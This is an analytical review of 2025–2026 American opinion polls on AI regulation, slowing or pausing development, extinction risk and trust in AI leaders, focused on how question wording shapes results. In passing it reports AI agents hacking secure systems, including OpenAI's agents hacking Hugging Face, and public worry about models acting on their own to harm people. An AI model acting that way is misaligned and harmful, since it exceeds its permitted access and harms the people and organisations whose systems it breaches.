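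The 12-point gap can't be compared directly with Fox's 61-point margin for public interests over innovation, because the two are on different scales. If the two goals appeared equally often, people chose about 56% of the safety-first proposals and 44% of the others. If the researchers also drew each proposal in a pair independently, half of the pairs would have had the same goal on both sides, so the goal could not have decided the choice. Safety-first proposals would have been chosen 50% of the time in pairs where both put safety first, so to average 56% overall, they would have been chosen in about 62% of the pairs where the goals differed.

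Even 62% is well below Fox's 80%. People in the experiment had three features to weigh, and some may have cared more about who was in charge. Both proposals were forms of regulation, so people could choose innovation without rejecting rules. On a seven-point scale, people rated even the less popular kinds of proposals above the midpoint.

### Is support for rules cheap?

Critics argue that these polls overstate support because respondents give up nothing by agreeing to a rule. Most questions that mention a downside describe it as slower development or red tape, which sounds like a problem for companies. The figures above partly support this argument, since the largest majorities come from statements that mention no downside, and a single unfavorable description reduced support for one bill from a majority to a minority.

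Defenders answer that support stays high across sponsors, parties and wordings. A Democratic and a Republican firm jointly run the Fox poll, and Fox has no obvious reason to want the same result as the AI Policy Institute. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that voters prefer rules even when the question mentions the risk of losing America's lead.

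The evidence favors the defenders' view that more Americans support guardrails than oppose them. In the questions covered here that explained a rule's purpose and gave an argument against it, supporters always outnumbered opponents, usually by more than two to one. Support was often between 55% and 75%, a more realistic range than 80% to 89% for a specific rule with organized opponents.

The critics' point about personal costs is harder to settle. Only the Chamber told respondents that a rule could eliminate jobs in their state, but it also left out the dangers the rule addressed, so nobody can tell whether the warning or the omission did more to reduce support. A pollster could find out by randomly assigning respondents to read about the dangers, the job losses, both or neither.

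## Do Americans want AI development slowed or stopped?

Headlines that Americans want AI to slow down come from questions about four different opinions: that AI is moving faster than expected, that it is moving too fast, that AI companies should slow down, and that they should stop until they meet some condition. Someone can hold one of these opinions and reject the next. For example, a voter may think AI is moving too fast but not want American companies to slow down, because Chinese companies might not.

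### Faster than expected, or too fast?

In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults how the pace of AI development compared with what they had expected. It was faster for 51%, about as fast for 38%, and not as fast for 8%. These answers measure surprise, not whether people want development slowed. A programmer who loves the latest coding tools could answer "faster", and someone who has dreaded rapid progress for years could answer "about as fast".

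More people agree when asked whether AI is moving too fast. A month before the Quinnipiac poll, 63% of adults chose "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). If both polls are accurate, at least 12% of adults think AI is moving too fast even though its pace hasn't exceeded their expectations.

Several pollsters asked similar questions in 2026. Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in January. YouGov (2026) asked adult citizens in a poll for *The Economist* in early May, then asked again in a second *Economist* poll three weeks later and in another poll in late July. The AP-NORC poll that Labow describes is the most recent.

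| Poll, 2026 | Population | Too fast | About right | Too slow | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Registered voters | About 60% | About 30% | 6% | Not reported |
| Pew Research Center, February | Adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | Adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | Adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| YouGov, July | Adult citizens | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% |
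| AP-NORC, September | Adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The share saying "too fast" fell from 71% to 65% in three weeks, probably because the two questions offered different answers. The early May figures add up to 100%, which suggests that people could not choose "not sure". In the later poll, 12% gave none of the three answers. Among people who gave an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was 71% in the first poll and 74% in the second.

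Fox asked about the use of AI, while the other polls asked about its development or progress. An office worker who thinks her employer adopted chatbots too hastily could answer "too quickly" without having a view on whether OpenAI should train a larger model. Questions about development also don't show why people answered as they did. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, is most worried about the loss of jobs, including his own. A limit on driverless trucks might help him more than delaying the most advanced models.

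Overall, the share saying "too fast" was about the same in September as in February, despite the summer's security breaches. But Democrats and Republicans may have moved apart. In early May, YouGov found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In AP-NORC's poll, the Democratic figure was almost the same, but only 54% of Republicans agreed. Trump's opposition to a slowdown may have influenced some Republicans, though the two polls also differ in sampling and wording.

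### How a middle option draws answers

Quinnipiac and AP-NORC interviewed adults on almost the same days in September. AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, while Quinnipiac found that 77% thought AI companies should slow down (47%) or stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated (30%). Taken literally, these answers imply that at least 13% of adults wanted companies to slow down or stop but did not think AI was developing too fast. The 13-point gap is about three times the margin of error for the comparison.

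The answers each poll offered could explain much of the difference between them. AP-NORC offered one answer to people who wanted slower development, while Quinnipiac offered two, one mild and one strong. People may take the range of answers as a hint about which opinions are normal, so slowing down may seem more moderate when a complete stop is also on the list.

A middle option in a poll question attracts people who hold a moderate view, but also people with no firm view who see it as a safe compromise. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 20% of likely voters said states should be free to set their own AI rules and 16% said states should not regulate AI at all. Half chose the middle option, which was to let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law. Without that option, some of them would have chosen each of the other two answers, but we can't tell from the poll how many.

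"Slow down" is a similar compromise in Quinnipiac's question. It commits people to very little, because it covers both a company that releases a new model every four months instead of every three and one that waits five years.

Adding "slow down" and "stop" gives a fair figure for the share of people who want AI companies to go slower than they do now, but not for the share who would support a pause. If Quinnipiac had asked only a yes-or-no question about whether companies should pause the development of powerful AI, the 30% who chose stopping would presumably say yes. Most of the 23% who chose neither slowing nor stopping would probably say no or give no opinion. The result would then depend on the 47% who chose slowing down. Support for a pause would be 30% if none of them backed it, about 54% if half did, and 77% if all did. An opponent of a pause could also use the same answers to report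 that 70% of Americans did not choose to stop AI development.

When pollsters have asked people directly about a pause, about two-thirds have supported it. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) describes a survey of 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025. Verasight first told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place, and gave no argument against the idea. A few weeks later, the Future of Life Institute asked about an immediate pause until safety is proven, in a survey described in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

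| Poll | Measure | Other answers | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | Temporary pause | Oppose, not sure | 67% |
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | Immediate pause | Neither, oppose, not sure | Just under two-thirds |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban | No regulation, not sure | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down, two other options | 30% |
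| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban | Guardrails, not sure | 21% |

Support for stopping was less than half as high in the two questions that let people choose a milder restriction. Offering a neutral answer apparently does not have the same effect. Almost two-thirds of people in the Future of Life Institute's survey supported a pause, even though they could say they neither supported nor opposed it.

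In Verasight's survey, 36% strongly favored a pause and 31% somewhat favored it. The 36% is close to the 30% who chose stopping in Quinnipiac's poll, perhaps because people who only somewhat favor a pause prefer slowing down when that is an option. But the polls were more than a year apart, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

CBS News headlined its September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. More of Quinnipiac's respondents also chose slowing than stopping, although neither answer had a majority on its own. CBS also found Americans optimistic about scientific advances in AI, which is a reason to prefer slowing to stopping.

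### Support for several policies at once

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so more than a third must have supported both. These respondents may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or may have preferred either policy to the present course.

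Some respondents gave contradictory answers. Among those who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but even more supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. They may have been agreeing with whatever they were asked about, or answering carelessly.

The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults for the survey by text message and through an online panel. Respondents read much longer descriptions of AI than most polls provide. One described "expert-level AI" that works as well as skilled professionals and pursues complex goals on its own. Another described "superhuman AI" and included the claim that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The descriptions mentioned both great benefits and great risks, but people who have just read about AI systems improving themselves may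 answer differently from people who haven't.

The survey also asked people to choose one answer about how developers should proceed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 17% said that nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and 40% wanted it held back until developers prove it safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 64% chose one of these two answers, including 30% who said never. Only 5% wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible.

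The totals of 57% and 64% are about twice the share that chose stopping in Quinnipiac's poll. One likely reason is that Quinnipiac asked about stopping work that companies are already doing, while the institute asked about kinds of AI that it described as still to come. People can support holding back future AI without losing tools they already use, such as ChatGPT.

### Stop until what?

The 30% who chose stopping in Quinnipiac's poll wanted companies to wait "until their safety can be evaluated". Companies may already meet this condition if it is read loosely. The AI Policy Institute told voters in its June questionnaire that the federal government was working with major AI companies so that government experts could test the most advanced models before release. On a strict reading, a test would have to predict how an AI system will behave in situations nobody has thought of. Such a test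 might take decades to develop or prove impossible.

The word "can" adds to the uncertainty. Read literally, the condition allows development to resume once a reliable test exists, even if the systems then fail it. Most respondents probably assumed the systems would also have to pass.

Quinnipiac did not specify who would do the evaluating. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report on a Gallup survey in which 72% of adults said independent experts should test AI systems before release, while 48% said the government should and 37% said each company should. A supporter of stopping who pictured independent experts doing the evaluating might not accept a company's own tests.

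Other pollsters attached different conditions. Verasight's was stronger regulations, which Congress could meet by passing a law, even if nobody had learned more about whether the systems were safe. The Future of Life Institute's condition, that safety is "proven", is much harder to meet, because even car manufacturers can't prove that a car is safe in every situation.

In September, Data for Progress polled likely voters on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator sets rules. More than two-thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. But the bill would also ban superintelligent AI, so the result combines support for a temporary halt with support for an open-ended ban.

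These pauses had similar support, but they could last anywhere from a few months to forever.

### Would people give up a lead over China?

A Fox News poll in December 2025 made people choose between safety and staying ahead of China, which Quinnipiac's poll did not. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 8 in 10 registered voters favored developing AI carefully to manage potential risks to the United States. The other 2 in 10 preferred advancing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

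As Balara describes it, the question is balanced in form, because each answer combines a way of developing AI with a reason for it. But the wording favors "careful" over "rapid", since few people would want to be called careless. A voter who sees Chinese superiority in AI as a risk to the United States could also choose the careful answer for that reason. Neither answer mentions its drawbacks, so voters could choose care while assuming the United States would stay ahead anyway. The headline's "go slow" is also a stronger claim than "careful", since a company can be both careful and quick.

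The mention of China may have changed some answers. In the December poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to favor the careful approach. A month later, when Fox News asked only whether the use of AI was moving too quickly, the older voters were more likely to say yes. They were also more cautious in May, when Fox asked about public interests and innovation. Perhaps older voters worry more about both AI and China, so mentioning China offsets some of their caution. Each age group is only a fraction of a sample of about 1,000 voters, so this is weak evidence at best.

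Other pollsters have asked people to choose between care and speed without mentioning China in either answer. Gallup conducted its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American competitiveness in technology. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports a similar question from the Axios Harris 100 Poll, and Rutgers asked one in August 2026. The last column of the table excludes undecided respondents.

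| Poll | Care | Speed | Result | Care, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Keep safety and security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 80% to 9% | 90% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful approach to manage risks | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% | 80% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Government review before release | No new review requirements, help companies develop AI quickly | 69% to 19% | 78% |
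| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right, even if progress is slower | Rapid advances | 77% to 23% | 77% |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of risks | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% to 25% | 70% |

The Axios Harris question is the least balanced because it contrasted getting AI right with rushing and risking mistakes, which hardly anyone wants. Gallup's question was more balanced because it gave each side a drawback, although "reducing rules" may sound like removing an existing protection. Rutgers gave each side a short, plausible reason and found the smallest majority.

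The AI Policy Institute asked the question closest in subject to Fox's. The question's introduction mentioned the argument for staying ahead of foreign competitors, but the answer favoring speed did not repeat it. The answer favoring safety listed cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure. Even with this favorable wording, safety review had less support than a careful approach did in the Fox poll, partly because 12% of voters were not sure.

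None of these five questions told people that choosing caution would make the United States fall behind. Change Research did mention the risk of losing America's lead, and voters still preferred safety. Americans also value that lead. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, so at least 59% gave both answers. Some of them may not have seen a conflict, because only 22% thought the country was falling behind and 32% weren't sure where it stood.

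Voters can favor keeping America's lead in AI when the alternative is something other than safety. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters which goal they put first in AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. So the Fox result doesn't mean that most voters don't care about competition with China.

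Countries could avoid the choice by slowing down together, but support for international action is weaker. In the same AI Policy Institute poll, 55% of respondents supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% were opposed, after reading the objection that China would continue without restrictions. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that in Fox's May poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats favored coordination, and about 6 in 10 Republicans opposed it. Neither poll included a question about a joint slowdown.

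### Enforcement, length and cost

Most of these questions don't specify who would make AI companies slow down. Data for Progress is a partial exception, because the bill it tested would create a regulator. Companies could slow down voluntarily, Congress could require it, or governments could agree on it by treaty, and someone who likes one of these methods may reject another. When Fox asked in December who should oversee AI, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. A month later, 63% had little or no confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

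The polls are also vague about how long a pause or ban would last. Verasight called its pause "temporary", and the AI Policy Institute described its ban as lasting "for the time being". Supporters of a six-month pause and of a twenty-year pause would therefore have given the same answer.

The questions also don't mention that slower progress could delay things respondents want for themselves. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 75% said the same of making education and health care available regardless of income or location. Pollsters could ask a harder question by describing the harm that a five-year pause might prevent, then asking whether people would accept the pause if it delayed some medical treatments by five years.

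## How many Americans think AI could end human life?

Three national polls taken between mid-September and late October 2026 seem to have produced very different results. Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A poll for the news site Politico found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. A poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos found that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

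The polls disagree mostly because pollsters asked different questions and the headline figures included different answers. A sudden change of opinion is an unlikely explanation.

### Where each headline draws the line

The firm Public First interviewed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Landymore's headline exaggerates, since there is no majority without the 26% who saw only a moderate risk.

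The ABC figure counts only people who chose "high risk". The other 67% may include many who see some lesser risk. Counting only the stronger answers in the other two polls brings the three figures much closer together.

| Poll, 2026 | Subject | Wider count | Stronger answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned: 73% | Very concerned: 38% |
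| Politico, September | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Moderate or higher: 63% | Significant or almost certain: 37% |
| ABC News, October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | – | High risk: 33% |

The close match is partly coincidence, because someone can be very concerned without thinking the risk is high. Still, most Americans express some worry about AI ending human life, and somewhat more than a third choose one of the stronger answers. A headline writer could accurately report either that most Americans see a real risk to humanity or that most do not see a high one.

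The news may have had a small effect. Public First began its interviews just after an Anthropic researcher quit, accusing the company of "gambling with our lives", and after Amodei called on American AI companies to slow down together. By the time of the ABC poll, Trump had announced his agreement with AI executives, which may have reassured some people.

### Concern is not a probability

Concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A parent may be very concerned about a 1% chance that a child has a serious illness and hardly concerned about a cold the child will almost certainly catch.

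In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how likely they thought nine possible causes of human extinction were, and how concerned they were about each. It skipped the concern question for any cause a person had called impossible. The table shows six of the nine causes.

| Possible cause of extinction | Very or somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
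| World war | 66% | 67% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| An act of God | 42% | 62% |
| A global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

The results for concern and likelihood were almost the same for AI but far apart for an act of God, perhaps because many believers do not fear one or see no way to prevent it. So asking about likelihood instead of concern does not necessarily lower the result much, provided that the count includes "somewhat likely", which is a less demanding answer than "high risk".

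Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 adults in the same month and found that 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The questions behind the three 2026 results set no time limit, so someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 500 years could have told Public First that it was almost certain.

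"Almost certain" is also ambiguous in a question about what AI "could" do. Some people may have meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and others only that it will almost certainly become powerful enough to do so.

### From "could threaten" to "will end"

Quinnipiac and YouGov both asked about concern, but YouGov's result was lower. YouGov asks how concerned people are that AI could bring about "the end of the human race". In September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If moderates fell between the two, about half of all Americans were concerned, more than 20 points below Quinnipiac's 73%.

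The wording probably explains much of that gap. AI could threaten human survival without ending it, and to agree with Quinnipiac's "could potentially", respondents only had to think such a threat was possible. A catastrophe that killed most people would also threaten humanity's "survival" without causing its "extinction". Politico's "destroy humanity" might mean extinction or the collapse of civilization.

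The answer options may also affect the results. When YouGov (2023) asked its question of 20,810 adults in April 2023, about 13% said they were not sure. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's telephone respondents did not choose one of the four graded answers. Some people who would have clicked "not sure" on a screen may have told an interviewer that they were somewhat concerned.

In August 2023, before the recent security breaches, an AI Policy Institute poll found that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% is therefore weak evidence that fear of extinction jumped in 2026.

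Pollsters can also add a condition or ask about a milder outcome. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies developed it without proper safeguards. A person who expects good safeguards could agree with that and still feel safe. The CBS News poll of September 2026 found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but a model could harm people without endangering humanity as a whole.

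### How extinction ranks among other risks

ABC News asked about extinction as one of several risks from the growth of AI. Extinction had by far the smallest share of "high risk" answers among these five.

| "High risk" from the growth of AI | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% | Majority | Majority | Majority |
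| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Asking people to rate several risks together encourages them to compare the risks. After hearing about hacking, which AI agents had already done that summer, a respondent may judge extinction a lower risk than if asked about it alone. Some people also avoid giving every item the highest rating. When a pollster asks only about extinction, people who are uneasy about AI in general may use that question to express their unease.

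The size of this effect is unknown, but YouGov's April 2023 poll is some evidence that it can be small. That poll asked about AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction, and 46% were concerned about AI. At most eleven days before its interviews ended, YouGov had asked about AI and extinction without mentioning other causes, and 46% were concerned then too, even though that question came right after one quoting fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which the later poll dropped. But YouGov's added threats could all cause extinction, while ABC's list consisted mostly of less extreme harms. A split-ballot experiment could measure the effect properly.

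The ranking itself is more reliable, because YouGov found a similar one in a different survey. When it asked about technology in general, 84% of respondents were concerned about the effect on misinformation and 83% about personal privacy, while 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

A lower rank does not mean people consider extinction less important. The word "high" has no fixed meaning. Most people would call a 5% chance of rain low but a 5% chance of a plane crash high. Some of the 33% may think extinction is unlikely but consider even a small chance too high.

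### The parties have moved apart

Democrats and Republicans differed by 16 points on extinction in the ABC poll. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, but Landymore reports that the two groups were equally likely to say "almost certain".

The gap was wider in an *Economist*/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, which covered the seriousness of AI's risks in general, not just extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. If the three groups were about the same size, the overall share would be about 42%. As the headline suggests, someone can consider the risks very serious and still expect large benefits.

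This division is fairly new. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. Since then, concern has risen by 19 points among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", which may have kept conservative concern from rising. Another possible explanation is that liberals have grown more suspicious of an industry whose executives appear beside him.

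Overall concern on YouGov's question fell before it rose. It was 46% in April 2023, 43% that November among 1,989 adults, and 36% by the end of 2024 in a survey of 1,110 adults described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* A comparison that starts in late 2024 will therefore show a much sharper rise than one that starts in early 2023.

People who know AI well are no less worried about it. In the 2024 survey, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned. In April 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Age may explain part of this gap, because adults under 30 were twice as likely to be concerned as those 65 and older, and younger people probably used the tools more.

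### How literally should readers take the answers?

Many people who say the danger is great do not answer other questions as though they expect a catastrophe. In the ABC poll, 33% of adults saw a high risk of extinction but only 17% called AI extremely bad for society, so at least 16% saw a high risk without calling AI extremely bad. Some of them may have been judging AI's effects so far, which could be good even if the future is dangerous. But a third of adults also saw a "big chance" of AI making everyday tasks easier, about the same share as saw a high risk of extinction, even though AI already makes such tasks easier for many people. Both answers may partly express a general feeling about AI.

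Politico's poll has a similar pattern. In it, 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, while 48% said AI was "good enough" and companies should pause development. Another 31% wanted development to continue for its benefits. So at least 15% of adults saw a moderate or greater risk but did not choose a pause. They may prefer safety rules, or doubt that a pause would work.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on The Argument's survey of 3,008 registered voters, which ended in early June. In the survey, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. More than nine in ten of them, or 25% of all voters surveyed, did not name AI as one of their two top issues. Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. The title's "don't care"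 goes too far, though, because a voter can care about a danger but doubt that politicians will do anything about it.

None of these polls asked for a percentage, which would be less vague than words and would separate people who put the chance of extinction at 1% from those who put it at 60%. But many people say 50% when they mean that they have no idea, and most round to familiar numbers. Someone who thinks the chance is one in 10,000 can't say so if the form accepts only whole percentages.

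The choice of average can then greatly change the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 people out of 100 put the chance of extinction at 1%, 30 say 50% because they don't know, and 10 say 90%. The mean is about 25%, but the median, the answer of the person in the middle, is 1%. A news story could report either figure as Americans' estimate of the chance that AI will end humanity.

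## What does distrust of AI leaders mean?

In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Trust in these leaders is different from trust in AI, though headlines often merge results about the two. For example, a person can trust a chatbot's recipes, distrust the company that makes it and have no opinion of its chief executive.

### Trust in what?

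In 2026, pollsters asked about trust in at least five different things. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey in which the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults about their trust in companies and the government. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a survey with Bentley University about trust in businesses that use AI.

| What people were judging | Poll, 2026 | Result |
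|---|---|---|
| Information generated by AI | Quinnipiac, March | Can trust it only some of the time or hardly ever: 76% |
| Businesses, to use AI responsibly | Bentley-Gallup | Trust them a lot or some: 27% |
| US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | Pew, February | Not too much or no confidence: 59% |
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac, September | Not so much trust or none at all: 74% |
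| The US government, to regulate AI effectively | Pew, February | Not too much or no confidence: 67% |

The news site Texas Scorecard (2026) reported Quinnipiac's March result as the share of people who can seldom "trust AI", without mentioning that the question was about information. A reader could take that to include trusting AI to drive a car or obey instructions. Doubts about information also extend beyond AI. In September, AP-NORC (2026) found that only 44% of adults trusted information from federal agencies.

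The gap between Pew's 59% and Quinnipiac's 74% doesn't prove that people distrust AI leaders more than AI companies. Pew asked about companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, so some respondents may have been thinking of their bank or employer. Quinnipiac also interviewed people seven months later, after the summer's security breaches.

### Honesty, competence or motives

People may distrust AI leaders because they think the leaders are dishonest, can't control what they build, want money and power, or don't care about ordinary people. Quinnipiac's question doesn't separate these reasons. A successful safety test might reassure someone who doubts the leaders' competence, but not someone who thinks the leaders would lie about the results.

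Much of the distrust is probably about motives. In May, CBS News asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power and replace human workers. Smaller majorities thought they wanted to advance science and medicine or make people's tasks simpler. Some respondents must therefore see both selfish and public-spirited motives.

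A general trust question also doesn't show which of the leaders' statements people disbelieve. AI executives have promised great benefits and warned of great dangers. In the September poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders, so at least 47% gave both answers. These people distrust AI leaders but share a worry that some executives have expressed.

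Some people may distrust AI leaders because they believe the leaders' warnings. An executive who calls a technology dangerous and keeps building it can seem reckless. Other people may think the warnings are a way to advertise powerful products or to win rules that hurt smaller competitors. To tell these groups apart, a pollster would have to ask whether people believe specific warnings and promises.

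In August, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust", according to Common Dreams. He wrote that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the tech industry for reasons that go back decades. This explanation suits him because it puts little of the blame on what AI companies have done, but readers can check part of it against polls on other institutions.

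### How AI leaders compare with other institutions

Gallup asks Americans every year how much confidence they have in a list of institutions. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,001 people, only small business (67%) and the military (61%) had the confidence of a majority. Large technology companies had the confidence of 20%, big business 17% and Congress 9%. Science wasn't on the 2026 list, but a majority had confidence in it in 2025, according to a Gallup article reposted by Media Confidential (2025).

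These figures aren't directly comparable with the 24% of adults who trust AI leaders. Gallup counts only people who have "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of confidence, while Quinnipiac's 24% includes people with "some" trust. Another 38% of Gallup's respondents had "some" confidence in large technology companies, and counting them raises the companies' total from 20% to 58%.

| Subject | Strongest positive answer | At least "some" | Strongest negative answers |
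|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies (Quinnipiac) | A lot: 3% | 24% | None at all: 45% |
| Large technology companies (Gallup) | A great deal: 9% | 58% | Very little or none: 41% |
| Big business (Gallup) | A great deal: 6% | 51% | Very little or none: 48% |
| Congress (Gallup) | A great deal: 4% | 43% | Very little or none: 54% |
| Small business (Gallup) | A great deal: 33% | 94% | Very little or none: 5% |

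AI leaders do much worse than Congress on the middle measure, but the two polls use different scales. Gallup offers one lukewarm answer, "some", while Quinnipiac offers two, "some" and "not so much". Comparing the strongest negative answers is somewhat fairer. By that measure, AI leaders are close to large technology companies and big business, and Congress does worse. Quinnipiac's "none at all" is stronger than Gallup's "very little", though, so AI leaders may be less trusted than the 45% suggests.

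The Bentley-Gallup survey offered answers more like Quinnipiac's, from "a lot" to none at all. It found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, only 3 points more than the 24% who trusted AI leaders, and that gap could easily be due to chance. The question's wording, given in Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026), doesn't single out the companies that build AI. Americans may therefore be about as wary of any business using AI as of the people who run AI companies.

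Gallup's older figures partly support Amodei. Between 1999 and 2026, confidence in big business fell from 30% to 17% and confidence in Congress from 26% to 9%, and much of that decline came before ChatGPT. But general distrust doesn't explain the recent rise in distrust of technology companies. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* reports that the share of Americans with very little or no confidence in technology companies rose from 32% in 2025 to 41% in 2026. No other institution on the list had a similar surge. The interviews ended in mid-June, before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, so that incident can't be the cause. Gallup's question doesn't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

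### Leaders many people have never heard of

In April 2026, Verasight asked 2,000 adults what they thought of several technology executives. It published the results as *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026), *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) and *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026). Altman runs OpenAI, and Musk's businesses include the AI developer xAI. The table also includes Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), conducted in June, and an early 2025 Pew Research Center survey of adults, which asked about Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta.

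| Executive and poll | Favorable | Unfavorable | Neutral or not sure | Not familiar or never heard of him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Verasight | 12% | 13% | 24% | 50% |
| Sam Altman, Verasight | 18% | 28% | 24% | 31% |
| Elon Musk, Verasight | 34% | 47% | 16% | 2% |
| Elon Musk, Napolitan | 42% | 48% | 9% | 2% |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Pew | About 25% | About 67% | Not reported | 6% |

Almost three-quarters of adults had neither a positive nor a negative opinion of Amodei, and the rest were evenly divided. Most people had an opinion of Musk and Zuckerberg, but not necessarily because of AI. Verasight identified Musk by Tesla, SpaceX and X, and many people know Zuckerberg mainly through Facebook and Instagram.

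Polls that don't let people say they are unfamiliar with someone can give very different results. In August, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab published a survey of 1,088 people aged 18 to 34. Euronews (2026) reports that a majority distrusted each of nine AI industry leaders to act responsibly, including about 75% who distrusted Amodei. According to TechSpot, 24% trusted him, compared with 31% for Altman, 30% for Musk and 29% for Zuckerberg. Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, with 35% trusting him and 65% distrusting him. Those figures add up to 100%, so respondents apparently had no "don't know" option.

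Public opinion of Amodei probably did not change from 13% unfavorable to 75% distrustful in four months. Many of the young adults had probably never heard of him and saw no reason to trust a stranger. That could also explain why he did worse than Musk and Zuckerberg, whom far more people dislike. Common Dreams quotes a description of the results as "appalling approval ratings", but people can decline to trust someone without disapproving of him.

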